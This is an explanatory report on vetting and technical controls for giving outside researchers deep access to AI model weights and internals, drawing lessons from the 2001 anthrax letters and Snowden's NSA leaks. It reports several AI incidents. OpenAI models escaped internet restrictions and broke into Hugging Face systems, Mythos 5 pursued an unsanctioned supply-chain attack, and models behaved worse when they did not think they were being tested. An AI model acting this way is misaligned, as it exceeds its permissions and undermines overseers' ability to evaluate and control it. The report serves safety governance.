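# Researcher Vetting and Technical Controls for Access to AI Model Weights and Internals

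## What deep access is, and two ways to make it safe

Deep access to an AI model means any access beyond sending it prompts and reading its answers. The shallowest form lets a researcher retrain the model on examples they choose. Deeper access lets them watch the numbers inside the model change as it works, and the deepest gives them a complete copy. Some research on whether a model is safe requires deep access, but an outside researcher who has it could also leak or misuse what they obtain, so for security purposes they become an insider.

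A developer that receives such a request therefore has to decide whom to let in and what to let them do. OpenAI made both choices in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that will examine its models and safeguards from within the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, is sending six people for four months under agreed limits on access, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Developers can also refuse, as Anthropic did two months earlier when it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

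### What is inside a model

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers using values set during training. These values are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

Activations are the intermediate results that the layers produce. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. The final layer produces the logits, one raw score for each possible next word or word fragment. The software turns these scores into probabilities and then picks the next word or fragment.

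Training uses gradients. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the model's error would change if that weight moved slightly. If L is the error on an example and w is a weight, a training step replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Fine-tuning continues this process on a trained model with a smaller set of new examples. Testers can also take the gradient with respect to the input to find which change of wording would most increase the chance of an answer the model should not give. The model's internals are its weights, activations and gradients.

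### Three levels of access

Evaluators, companies and regulators long had no common vocabulary for how much of a model an outsider gets to see. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed one with three access levels (AL) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | What the developer opens | A research task it permits |
|---|---|---|
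| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers, the reasoning the model writes out before answering, versions saved during training, and variants without training to refuse | Measuring how much the model could help with a cyberattack once it no longer refuses |
| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the responses of its safety filters | Fine-tuning on harmful examples to see whether a suppressed ability comes back |
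| AL3, white-box | All of AL2, plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, and the safety filters themselves | Reading activations for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

Each level also includes information about the model and a minimum access period, which is 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and longer for AL3. In practice, evaluators have had less time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got a week or less.

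The boundaries between the levels are less settled than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues' definition of AL3 does not include handing over the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, uses the same three labels but includes the weights in AL3. Two parties could therefore agree to "AL3" while one expects an interface to the model's activations and the other expects the weights.

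White-box access was also largely untried on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, although it matters most there. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had used it on such a model. The evidence for its value came from models that anyone can download.

### Why prompts are not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make a detailed research case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Their basic point is that there are too many possible inputs to search, so a tester who can only prompt a model finds failures only where they think to look. A finite set of queries can prove that a failure exists but not, without further assumptions, that there are none.

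Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to conservatives and liberals could run many conversations using prompts alone, find no difference, and still not know much. With access to activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not have the information it would need to pander.

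Another argument for deep access is efficiency, because an attacker can use gradients to decide where to search. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open models, then transferring the results. A further argument is that fine-tuning, sometimes on only a handful of harmful examples, can bring back abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to apply the most thorough ones at scale.

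Since 2024 a different problem has become prominent. Testing by prompts relies on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use, but recent models can often tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts in which frontier models distinguished tests from real use with a score of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 when acting as agents, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six open-weight models and found a distinction between testing and deployment in all of them. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model frequently remarked that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable.

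Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI in which the company's o3 model behaved noticeably worse when it was not reasoning about being tested. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Removing passages in which it considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

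Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of its test awareness. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed test awareness 0.8% of the time, while analysis of the activations put unspoken awareness at 6.5%. Anthropic also used steering, which means changing activations while the model runs, to suppress the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Some forms of misbehaviour then increased. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to activations and a way to steer them, at least wherever the developer's own testers use them.

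Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, and it stands to gain from the access it recommends. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit reasoning text, which is more than ordinary black-box access but much less than full white-box access. The Mythos Preview result is better evidence for the value of access to activations, and it came from the developer.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access improves lie detection. They trained probes, small neural networks for detecting lies, on four open-weight language models and varied the data each probe received. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer's activations, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer's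 activations. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

Limited access gave most of the benefit of broad access, which should encourage a cautious developer. The results also show a limit to detecting lies from activations. Probes with full access and all the data scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types.

The benefit of deep access varies by task, so the case for it has to be made task by task. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people, deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, and making more queries usually reduced it more. When they tried to catch a developer who swaps in a false response, a probe with access only to final predictions scored 0.50, the same as chance, however many queries it had. Other methods might get more out of the same access, so the scores are minimums.

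### Vetting and technical controls

Grant that some tasks need it. The developer then has two broad ways to make the access safer.

Vetting means deciding whether to grant a person or organisation access, based on their identity, record and conduct. Technical controls limit what users can do, see or take away, whoever they are. They include interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, records of every query, caps on how much data may leave, and sealed hardware that runs a model without exposing it.

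An insider defects when they deliberately violate the terms of their access, whatever their motive. If p is the chance that a given user defects and D is the damage they could then do, the expected damage from that user is p × D. Vetting reduces this by lowering p, and technical controls reduce it by lowering D.

Vetting gives less protection as the number of users grows. If, for illustration, each vetted user independently has a one in a thousand chance of defecting, the chance that at least one of 100 users defects is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Among 1,000 users it is 63%, and halving each user's chance to one in two thousand only lowers that to 39%. If every user holds a copy of the weights, one defector is enough to leak them. A technical control does not weaken in this way as the group grows, though any user could exploit a flaw in it.

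The two approaches overlap in practice. Logging can lower p as well as D, because a user who knows that someone will read the query log may decide against misuse. Developers can also combine the approaches, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends for evaluators who work on a company's premises. These evaluators would be vetted and would have to wait before joining a competitor, and they would also be supervised, kept physically separate from unrelated work, and limited in what they can take offsite.

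The balance may shift from vetting towards technical controls. In a mid-2026 forum discussion under the post *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter predicted that AI companies will come to depend less on trusting their employees and more on limiting the damage an adversary could do with an employee's access, partly because models will be more capable and the workforce larger and less trusted. Interfaces built for that purpose would also make it easier to admit outsiders. This is one person's forecast, but the reasoning seems sound, because much of what protects a developer's systems from its own staff would also protect them from outsiders.

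### Four ways access goes wrong

Defection is only one risk. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation, unintentional compromise and misbehaviour by the model itself, and they treat stolen credentials as a route that cuts across their other categories. Stolen credentials are worth treating separately because the person doing the damage is someone the developer never considered admitting.

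The familiar case is someone who deliberately misuses their access. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets about the data centres where the company trains its AI. The employee's access came through their job.

Even careful vetting of a company cannot screen whoever later steals its credentials. Companies that used a chatbot from the software firm Salesloft had connected it to their customer records. In August 2025 attackers stole the chatbot's digital tokens and used them to copy large volumes of data.

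Sensitive information can be exposed by accident, without an adversary. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone who found it. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. Hurel and colleagues report no evidence that anyone exploited the exposure.

The model's own actions are the newest item on the list. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. Such incidents also happen outside AI developers. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain, which it calls "AISI's incident".

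Vetting mainly protects against researchers who would deliberately abuse their access. It may also reduce theft and carelessness somewhat if the developer inspects an organisation's security as well as its people, but a background check on a researcher does not restrain the model they are running. Technical controls address more of these risks. An access key limited to a few functions is less useful to a thief, and a well-isolated test environment confines both the researcher and the model.

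### Access that a developer can take back

The harm from any of these failures depends heavily on whether the developer can end the access. If a user reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer can stop the use by cancelling the account. Cancelling the account does not stop a user who has copied the weights. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that once a downloadable model is public, people can share it worldwide and indefinitely, and nobody can retract it. A leaked copy can spread the same way. Kembery and colleagues give fine-tuning through a developer's interface as an example of access that remains reversible.

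Reversible access still carries risks. Someone has to remember to switch it off, and Hurel and colleagues list access that outlives its authorised period as a separate risk. Cancelling an account prevents future use, but the user keeps what they have already learned. They can infer details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and a competitor can train an imitation on enough of its answers. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations may even allow a user to reconstruct the weights.

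Most research does not require giving researchers a copy of the model's weights, which is irreversible. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access through an interface that lets auditors run any process on the model but not copy its weights. In their comparison of techniques, this kind of access permits gradient-based attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning, just as full white-box access does. Copying the weights is the only technique on their list that requires full white-box access. In 2024, they considered it an open problem to build an interface flexible enough for rigorous work and secure enough to prevent reconstruction of the model. They proposed secure rooms on the developer's premises for auditors who need more freedom than an interface allows.

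## Bruce Ivins and the 2001 anthrax letters

AI developers have little experience giving outsiders deep access to their models. Laboratories have trusted researchers with dangerous pathogens for decades, and the 2001 anthrax letters are the best-known American case in which that trust appears to have been misplaced.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and Florida and to two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least 22 people developed anthrax, and five died. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and one of Washington's mail-sorting centres stayed shut for more than two years. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the source of these figures, concludes that Bruce Ivins sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins had spent more than 20 years working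 on anthrax vaccines at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

Ivins never stood trial. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment in July 2008 when he took a fatal overdose.

### The evidence and its limits

Investigators looked into more than 1,000 people. For a time the most famous was Steven Hatfill, who was wrongly suspected. He had worked at the same institute as Ivins until 1999, and the investigators' interest in him became widely known in August 2002. Hatfill had had access to the Ames strain, the variety of anthrax in the letters, and had filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used against it. Many people had also told the FBI they suspected him.

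Genetic analysis eventually cleared Hatfill and pointed to Ivins. Scientists grew spores from the letters on plates and noticed that some colonies looked different from the rest. They traced the differences to particular mutations, then looked for four genetic markers in a repository of Ames samples that the FBI had gathered from laboratories. In 2007 the FBI concluded that the spores in the letters descended from a single flask, labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms that held it.

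The rest of the case was circumstantial. In the days before each mailing, Ivins worked alone in the laboratory late at night and at weekends. This was not his habit before or afterwards, and he could not give investigators a good reason for it. His vaccine programme was failing before the attacks and recovered after them. The letters went into a mailbox outside a building that housed a sorority he had been obsessed with since college.

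At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, reviewed the laboratory science. It reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from RMR-1029 but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility investigators had not rigorously explored. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time the attacker needed, and said the work could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. This weakens the Department of Justice's argument that Ivins was one of very few people able to make such pure spores.

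The committee took no view on Ivins's guilt and did not review the rest of the evidence. A later 77-page official review supported the committee's doubts, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*.

Any lesson from this case about spotting a future attacker depends on Ivins having sent the letters, but the evidence about how the laboratory guarded its anthrax is valid regardless of who sent them.

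### What the laboratory allowed

Ivins was the sole custodian of the flask. He also had "unrestricted and unobserved access" at any hour to the hot suites, the sealed rooms for work with anthrax, according to a later psychiatric review quoted in emptywheel's critical blog post *FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire*. Nobody else had to be present, so he could work there alone at night. The laboratory forbade researchers to dry anthrax into powder, but it had equipment that could do so.

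The lab also kept poor track of its stocks. *Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) describes two government reviews from 2002, by a Sandia National Laboratories team and by Army auditors, which had stayed out of public view for nine years. Procedures were so lax that any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have walked out with a few drops of anthrax. New staff worked with dangerous germs before their background checks were complete. The personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 people who had left. No rules covered moving specimens between buildings, and a test tube of Ivins's spores once sat for weeks in a refrigerator in another building.

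Better records would have been of limited value because, as the Sandia team pointed out, a malevolent worker could take a small amount and grow more, or hide the loss in some other way. The National Research Council found that the spores in the letters did not come straight from the flask, so if RMR-1029 was their source, someone had taken a seed sample and grown it separately. A person checking the flask afterwards might have found nothing missing.

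The gaps also bear on whether Ivins was guilty, because they would have helped any other thief as much as him. The Justice Department responds that the FBI investigated everyone with card-key access to the hot suites and everyone with even theoretical access to the spores. That was a serious effort, but investigators would have started with a much more reliable list of people to investigate if the laboratory had kept sound records of who handled what.

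Vetting was the main protection against a researcher who already had authorized access. When Ivins joined in 1980, the federal Office of Personnel Management ran the background checks. After that, he reported his own history on an annual medical form. The Army was doing its own checks by 2001 and gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. It did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009, according to CBS News' *Panel* (2011), an Associated Press report.

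### The psychiatric records

In 2009, at the Justice Department's request, the chief judge of the federal court in Washington authorised a panel to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records and draw lessons from them. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel had nine members: six psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two American Red Cross officials. Its 285-page report appeared in March 2011.

The panel concluded that Ivins had a significant history of mental illness when the institute hired him. It said that if officials had known about this history, it would have disqualified him from a Secret-level clearance and so kept him away from anthrax.

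Part of the explanation is that Ivins left his psychiatric history off the annual medical forms. But he gave background investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired, and they neither interviewed her nor read her records. He had signed several waivers of medical privacy, so the law did not prevent them from doing either. A panel member, Ronald Schouten, later described two more missed chances in a talk that NTI's *Risky Business* summarises. Ivins had written question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms, and nobody asked him why. His therapists had sent letters that should have raised concern, but nobody read them because of their "length and illegibility".

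In Ivins's last months at the institute, many of his colleagues noticed that he was deteriorating, and at one point he had a black eye from a drunken fall. The panel found that they did not report what they saw or take any other action.

Critics attacked both the panel's independence and its reasoning. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had worked as an FBI consultant during the investigation, as Ryan notes in *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (2011). Saathoff suggested the panel himself, according to emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011). He then appointed the other members, according to a Los Angeles Times article quoted in the blog post *Psychologizing Bruce Ivins* (2011), which also notes that he was president of the organisation that published the report. A reviewer with those ties had little reason to question the FBI's theory, and the panel took it as given.

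In The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, the forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson objected that the panel said it had no predisposition about guilt, yet concluded that Ivins was the mailer partly from his psychological disposition. She added that there have been too few bioterrorists to build a reliable profile. The panel replied in Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) that it neither used nor derived a bioterrorist profile and that none of its members believes one exists.

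That reply does not address the problem of hindsight. The panel read one man's file knowing what he was alleged to have done, and it was not asked to find other scientists with similar files who had worked for decades and harmed nobody. Its account of the screening is much less open to this objection, because whether an investigator telephoned the psychiatrist in 1980 does not depend on what happened in 2001.

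### Careless screening or weak signs?

On one reading of the case, vetting would have worked if people had done it properly. The unread letters and the psychiatrist nobody called strongly support this reading. Other cases suggest that such lapses are common. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Hasan had defended suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors for years, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and Hasan was about to become another base's responsibility.

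A developer should take that as a warning about how vetting works in practice. The people who run the checks will be busy, and some will want the applicant to pass.

The competing view is that signs like those in Ivins's file predict very little, however carefully anyone reads them. The fullest official statement of this view is *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely. The board listed the traits it would want in a researcher, such as emotional stability and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, then looked for ways to measure them. It found that psychological tests can detect major disorders but that identifying someone with malevolent intent is extremely difficult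 or impossible. Heavy debt might make a person easier to bribe, but the board judged credit checks "essentially meaningless" as a measure of vulnerability across a group that ranged from graduate students to tenured professors. It found no objective way to use the results of any of the assessments to judge reliability.

Studies that begin with known offenders can make warning signs look more useful than they are. Bunn and Sagan cite research in which 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had drawn the attention of supervisors or coworkers beforehand. The figure leaves out harmless employees who also drew attention, so it cannot be used to judge how well drawing attention predicts sabotage. The panel's work on Ivins has the same weakness, and it covers only one person.

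The dates in Ivins's career also count against relying on initial screening. He worked at the institute for 21 years before the letters, so a judgement made in 1980 would have had to hold for two decades. Later checks did no better. The Army cleared him in 2004, during the largest bioweapons investigation in American history, and he kept his access to the Ames strain until the FBI searched his home in November 2007. If carelessness is again the explanation, several different sets of screeners must have been careless.

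Hatfill's case shows the opposite error. Tips from the public and scientists, and behaviour that looked suspicious, led investigators to suspect an innocent man. Physical evidence about a flask and a record of who could enter which rooms eventually distinguished Hatfill from Ivins.

Careless screening probably explains how Ivins gained access to the laboratory, since the standards the panel describes would have excluded him whether or not his illness made him dangerous. But careful screening would not necessarily have made the laboratory safe, because a researcher with a clean file would have had the same unobserved access to the same flask. A rule strict enough to exclude Ivins would also have excluded other people with psychiatric histories, and nobody has shown how many of them would have done harm.

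### How the rules changed

Before 2001 the select agent rules mainly covered shipping. Soon after the letters, Congress required any institution that held these agents to register, and anyone who wanted unescorted access to pass a Security Risk Assessment, a check of federal databases for criminal records, terrorist links and immigration status. The law bars certain groups outright, including people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs and anyone committed to a mental institution. It does not bar people for having seen a psychiatrist, as Ivins had before 1980. Ivins still had access to anthrax for several years under these rules, which suggests that he passed.

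In 2009, NSABB considered whether to go further and require personnel reliability programmes nationwide. These programmes were developed for nuclear and chemical weapons work and can include psychological tests, drug tests, polygraphs, credit checks and continuous monitoring by supervisors and peers. NSABB advised against the requirement. It argued that the rules were already much stronger, that there was little evidence for the extra checks and that the burden would drive good scientists into other fields or countries. Nuclear weapons research was secret from the start, whereas almost all research on select agents is unclassified and much of it is done in universities. The board thought a national programme might harm public health and national security more than an insider would.

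Some of NSABB's reasoning gives its conclusion only weak support. Fewer than 1% of applicants had failed the Security Risk Assessment, which NSABB took as a sign that institutions were already screening out unsuitable people, but the rate would also be low if the assessment rarely detected them. The board rejected psychological testing for lack of persuasive evidence, yet favoured engaged leadership, close teams and peer reporting because many of the people it consulted recommended them, without holding these measures to the same standard. NSABB's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* also reports a general lack of support for a two-person rule, although such a rule would have addressed Ivins's nights working alone more directly than any test of character.

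NSABB also lacked information about the most relevant case. Nobody had briefed it on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, and it published its report before the Justice Department's summary and the panel's findings came out. Culp argues in *Lessons not learned* that expert bodies drew the wrong conclusion from the letters and that microbiologists should face the same scrutiny as scientists who handle nuclear weapons material. The panel later found that screeners had missed Ivins's illness, but this does not refute NSABB's main point, because NSABB doubted whether finding such problems identifies dangerous people.

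The government eventually took a middle course. By early 2013 the rules placed the most dangerous agents in a category called Tier 1 and required each institution holding them to run a suitability programme. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* explains that an institution must assess people before giving them access, continue to assess them afterwards, and provide ways for staff to report concerns about themselves and each other. Each site designs its own programme within existing privacy and employment law. Anyone able to gain possession of an agent counts as having access, and this can include maintenance staff.

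Ivins left his history off his forms, and self-reporting works badly when an honest answer could end a career. The Federal Select Agent Program addresses this weakness by encouraging institutions to let people withdraw temporarily from Tier 1 work, for instance during a long illness, without having to report the withdrawal to the government. A researcher who can step back quietly has less reason to hide a problem. An AI developer could easily adopt the same practice.

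Fort Detrick also adopted an Army "biosurety" programme in 2003 that tracked its stocks more closely. By 2011, staff with access to the hot suites had to undergo regular medical, psychological and behavioural screening.

### How far the comparison with weights goes

The most important similarity between anthrax and model weights for security is that a thief can steal either without taking much or leaving a gap. NSABB contrasted pathogens with nuclear and chemical materials, which exist in fixed amounts that an inspector can weigh. Bacteria multiply, and twenty doublings turn a million cells into about a trillion, so a missing drop can matter as much as a missing flask. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory of a developer's servers after a theft would still show every set of weights in place.

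Withdrawing access does not undo a theft, whether of anthrax or of model weights. The Army cut Ivins off from the Ames strain in 2007, six years after the letters. Tracing the source is also hard. Ivins had sent small quantities from RMR-1029 to two other laboratories, so the FBI had to investigate people there as well. If a developer gave identical copies of its weights to several research groups and one copy leaked, the developer could not tell from the file alone which group was responsible.

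Stolen anthrax takes more skill to use than stolen weights. Someone who steals a drop of anthrax must still grow, purify and dry it without dying or attracting notice. Experts disagree about how hard that was in 2001, but it was certainly harder than copying a file. Someone who steals weights needs suitable computers to run them, but the copy works as it is, even for people with no special training. The difficulty of the work therefore gives a developer that hands over weights much less protection than it gives a laboratory.

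Other differences favour the developer. Most select agents occur in nature, so even perfect laboratory security would not keep them from a determined attacker, whereas the weights of a closed model exist only where the developer or a thief has put them. Weights are also harder to remove unnoticed. A guard at a laboratory door is very unlikely to notice a few drops of liquid, but a model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, and a system that limits outgoing data has a chance of stopping a transfer of that size.

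The largest difference is that Ivins could not have developed a vaccine without handling anthrax, whereas most safety research does not need a copy of the weights. The Army had to choose between trusting him with anthrax and doing without his work, though it could have watched him more closely. A developer that hands over a copy of the weights for research that does not need one is accepting a risk that Fort Detrick could not avoid.

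## Edward Snowden and the NSA, 2013

Edward Snowden's case is more like the theft of model weights than Ivins's is, because Snowden took computer files. He worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents he had copied. The agency then spent years installing controls that might have stopped him, and auditors checked its progress.

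The fullest official account of what Snowden did is a congressional review, summarized in the House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The review is openly hostile to him. To avoid disturbing a future trial, its staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The review is more reliable on dates and personnel records than on Snowden's character. For example, it accuses him of lying about why he left Army training, based on the word of an NSA security official. According to emptywheel's *Working Thread*, the committee never asked the Army, whose record supports Snowden.

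### Clearance and a poor reinvestigation

Snowden first received a Top Secret clearance in 2005, for a job at the reception desk of a University of Maryland research centre. Investigators found one person who advised against giving him access. He passed a polygraph. In 2006 he joined the CIA as an entry-level telecommunications technician. On his first overseas posting, his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions in about seven months about his behaviour, and he later flew home against orders.

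Snowden left the CIA for an NSA contractor in April 2009. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the NSA missed the CIA's concerns about him because of the timing of his move. The NSA checked the shared clearance database on 31 March and found nothing against him. The CIA updated his record on 20 April, but the database did not alert the NSA to the change. In 2010 his employer, by then Dell, tried to move him to work on CIA systems, and the CIA refused him access because of that record. Dell still sent him to an NSA site in Hawaii as a systems administrator in 2012. The committee could not say whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known about the CIA's concerns.

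A private company, U.S. Information Services, completed a periodic reinvestigation of Snowden in May 2011 and reported nothing negative. After the leaks, the government's National Counterintelligence Executive reviewed the company's work and called it "incomplete". The investigators had not tried to confirm his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. They also had not checked his account of a past security violation, which he had reported himself. The only character references they obtained were the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. After the reinvestigation, Snowden took a polygraph before moving to Hawaii. The first attempt was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

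A competent reinvestigation would probably have uncovered the CIA's complaints about Snowden, and he might have lost his access as a result. But the complaints in the published record concern insubordination and immaturity, and many people who quarrel with their managers never leak anything. As with Ivins, better screening might have excluded Snowden without anyone predicting what he would do.

### What he could reach and what he took

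Systems administrators need more access than ordinary users, called privileged access, to install software, repair faults and move files. As an administrator in Hawaii, Snowden moved large numbers of files between servers as part of his job. His privileges also let him open other employees' personal network drives, which his job did not require. In March 2013 he became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and gained access to still more documents. He flew to Hong Kong in May and on to Moscow in June, and Russia granted him asylum in August.

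Officials estimate that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from two classified networks. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of them. The committee says the vast majority of the documents he took concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with surveillance or privacy. Snowden says he has not shared the full collection with anyone.

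The extent of the harm is hard to establish. The committee says the disclosures caused massive damage and will eventually cost the government billions of dollars. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents to assess the greatest damage they could do, and identified 13 high-risk issues. Eight of these concern military capabilities, and the committee warns that American troops would face greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information. The committee also claims that Snowden has had contact with Russian intelligence since he reached Moscow. Snowden points out that he regularly criticises Russian policy at some risk to himself, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016).

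The NSA had to plan as though an adversary might have everything, whether or not Snowden was telling the truth. An AI developer whose weights someone had copied would be in the same position, because it could not find out who else had them.

### Which controls were missing

The House Intelligence Committee identifies some fairly simple measures that would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him. The NSA did not automatically detect the misuse of bulk-copying software. It had not disabled removable media, such as USB drives, on the computers of staff who did not need them for work, and it did not require a second person to take part when someone moved data onto such media. Snowden also kept his access to his old workplace after the job that had justified it ended.

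The committee was judging with hindsight. The limits on removable media are more convincing than the detection measures. Detection is difficult when an employee's ordinary work involves moving files in bulk, because theft and maintenance can look alike. The limits do not require anyone to recognise suspicious behaviour, and they would have applied to Snowden regardless of his intentions or what was in his file.

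A two-person rule can also work when no one knows in advance who is untrustworthy. Suppose one administrator in a thousand would steal data. If two administrators must act together and each decides independently, the chance that both are willing is one in a million. This figure holds only if the thief cannot choose their partner and the partner understands what they are approving. A colleague who approves requests out of courtesy adds almost no protection. The committee found that Snowden obtained co-workers' credentials by misleading them, so trust between colleagues can defeat a rule that depends on their vigilance.

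### How far the NSA got

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 initiatives. Its director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. The House committee separately directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to the administrators with the highest level of access and to some at the level below. Congress also pushed agencies towards continuous checks on cleared staff.

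Congress then asked for an independent audit, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors visited four sites and examined seven initiatives they considered especially important for limiting what insiders could do. A redacted version became public in June 2017 after a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

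| Initiative | What the auditors found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers of access | Model and policy in place | Effective |
| Count administrators and remove unneeded privileges | Review carried out | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites | Partial |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Some high-risk users not covered | Partial |
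| Monitor privileged users with software | Monitoring did not cover all of them | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Number rose | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to transfer data on removable media | Number rose | Not effective |

The auditors did not choose the seven initiatives at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of all 40 succeeded. The agency's own count of finished work was unreliable, because some initiatives it had reported as complete were only partly done. The seven included measures for guarding rooms and limiting privileges, but not two-person control over transfers to removable media, the measure most directly relevant to Snowden.

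The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users was flawed from the start because the agency did not know how many it had. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which it could no longer produce when the auditors asked for it. In the summer of 2013, it withdrew privileges from some users and required them to reapply with a justification. This gave the agency its first usable count, but it reported the exercise as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily. The totals are redacted in the released audit, so nobody outside government can tell how large the increase was.

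The same thing happened with data transfer agents, the staff whom the agency authorises to move data on removable media. The NSA had again relied on a manually kept list, which became corrupted in the months before the leaks. In January 2014 the agency required everyone who wanted the authority to apply for it. Officials had guessed how many people already held it, and fewer than that applied, so in March the NSA declared the reduction complete. The number of approved agents rose over the next 12 months.

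Three years after the audit, the NSA's inspector general was still finding data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person access controls, and removable media that staff had not properly scanned for viruses, according to Defense One (2019). The inspector general reported the same two failings for the six months to September 2021, eight years after Snowden's disclosures, according to ClearanceJobs (2022).

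The agency did improve in other ways. In the 2021 financial year, the NSA Office of the Inspector General found that the agency consistently carried out its policies in six of eight areas of computer security, up from one the year before. None had reached the next level, which requires measuring and managing how well the policies work. The published findings on two-person access do not give the number of rooms affected, so the problem may have shrunk considerably since 2016.

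### Why the rules are hard to sustain

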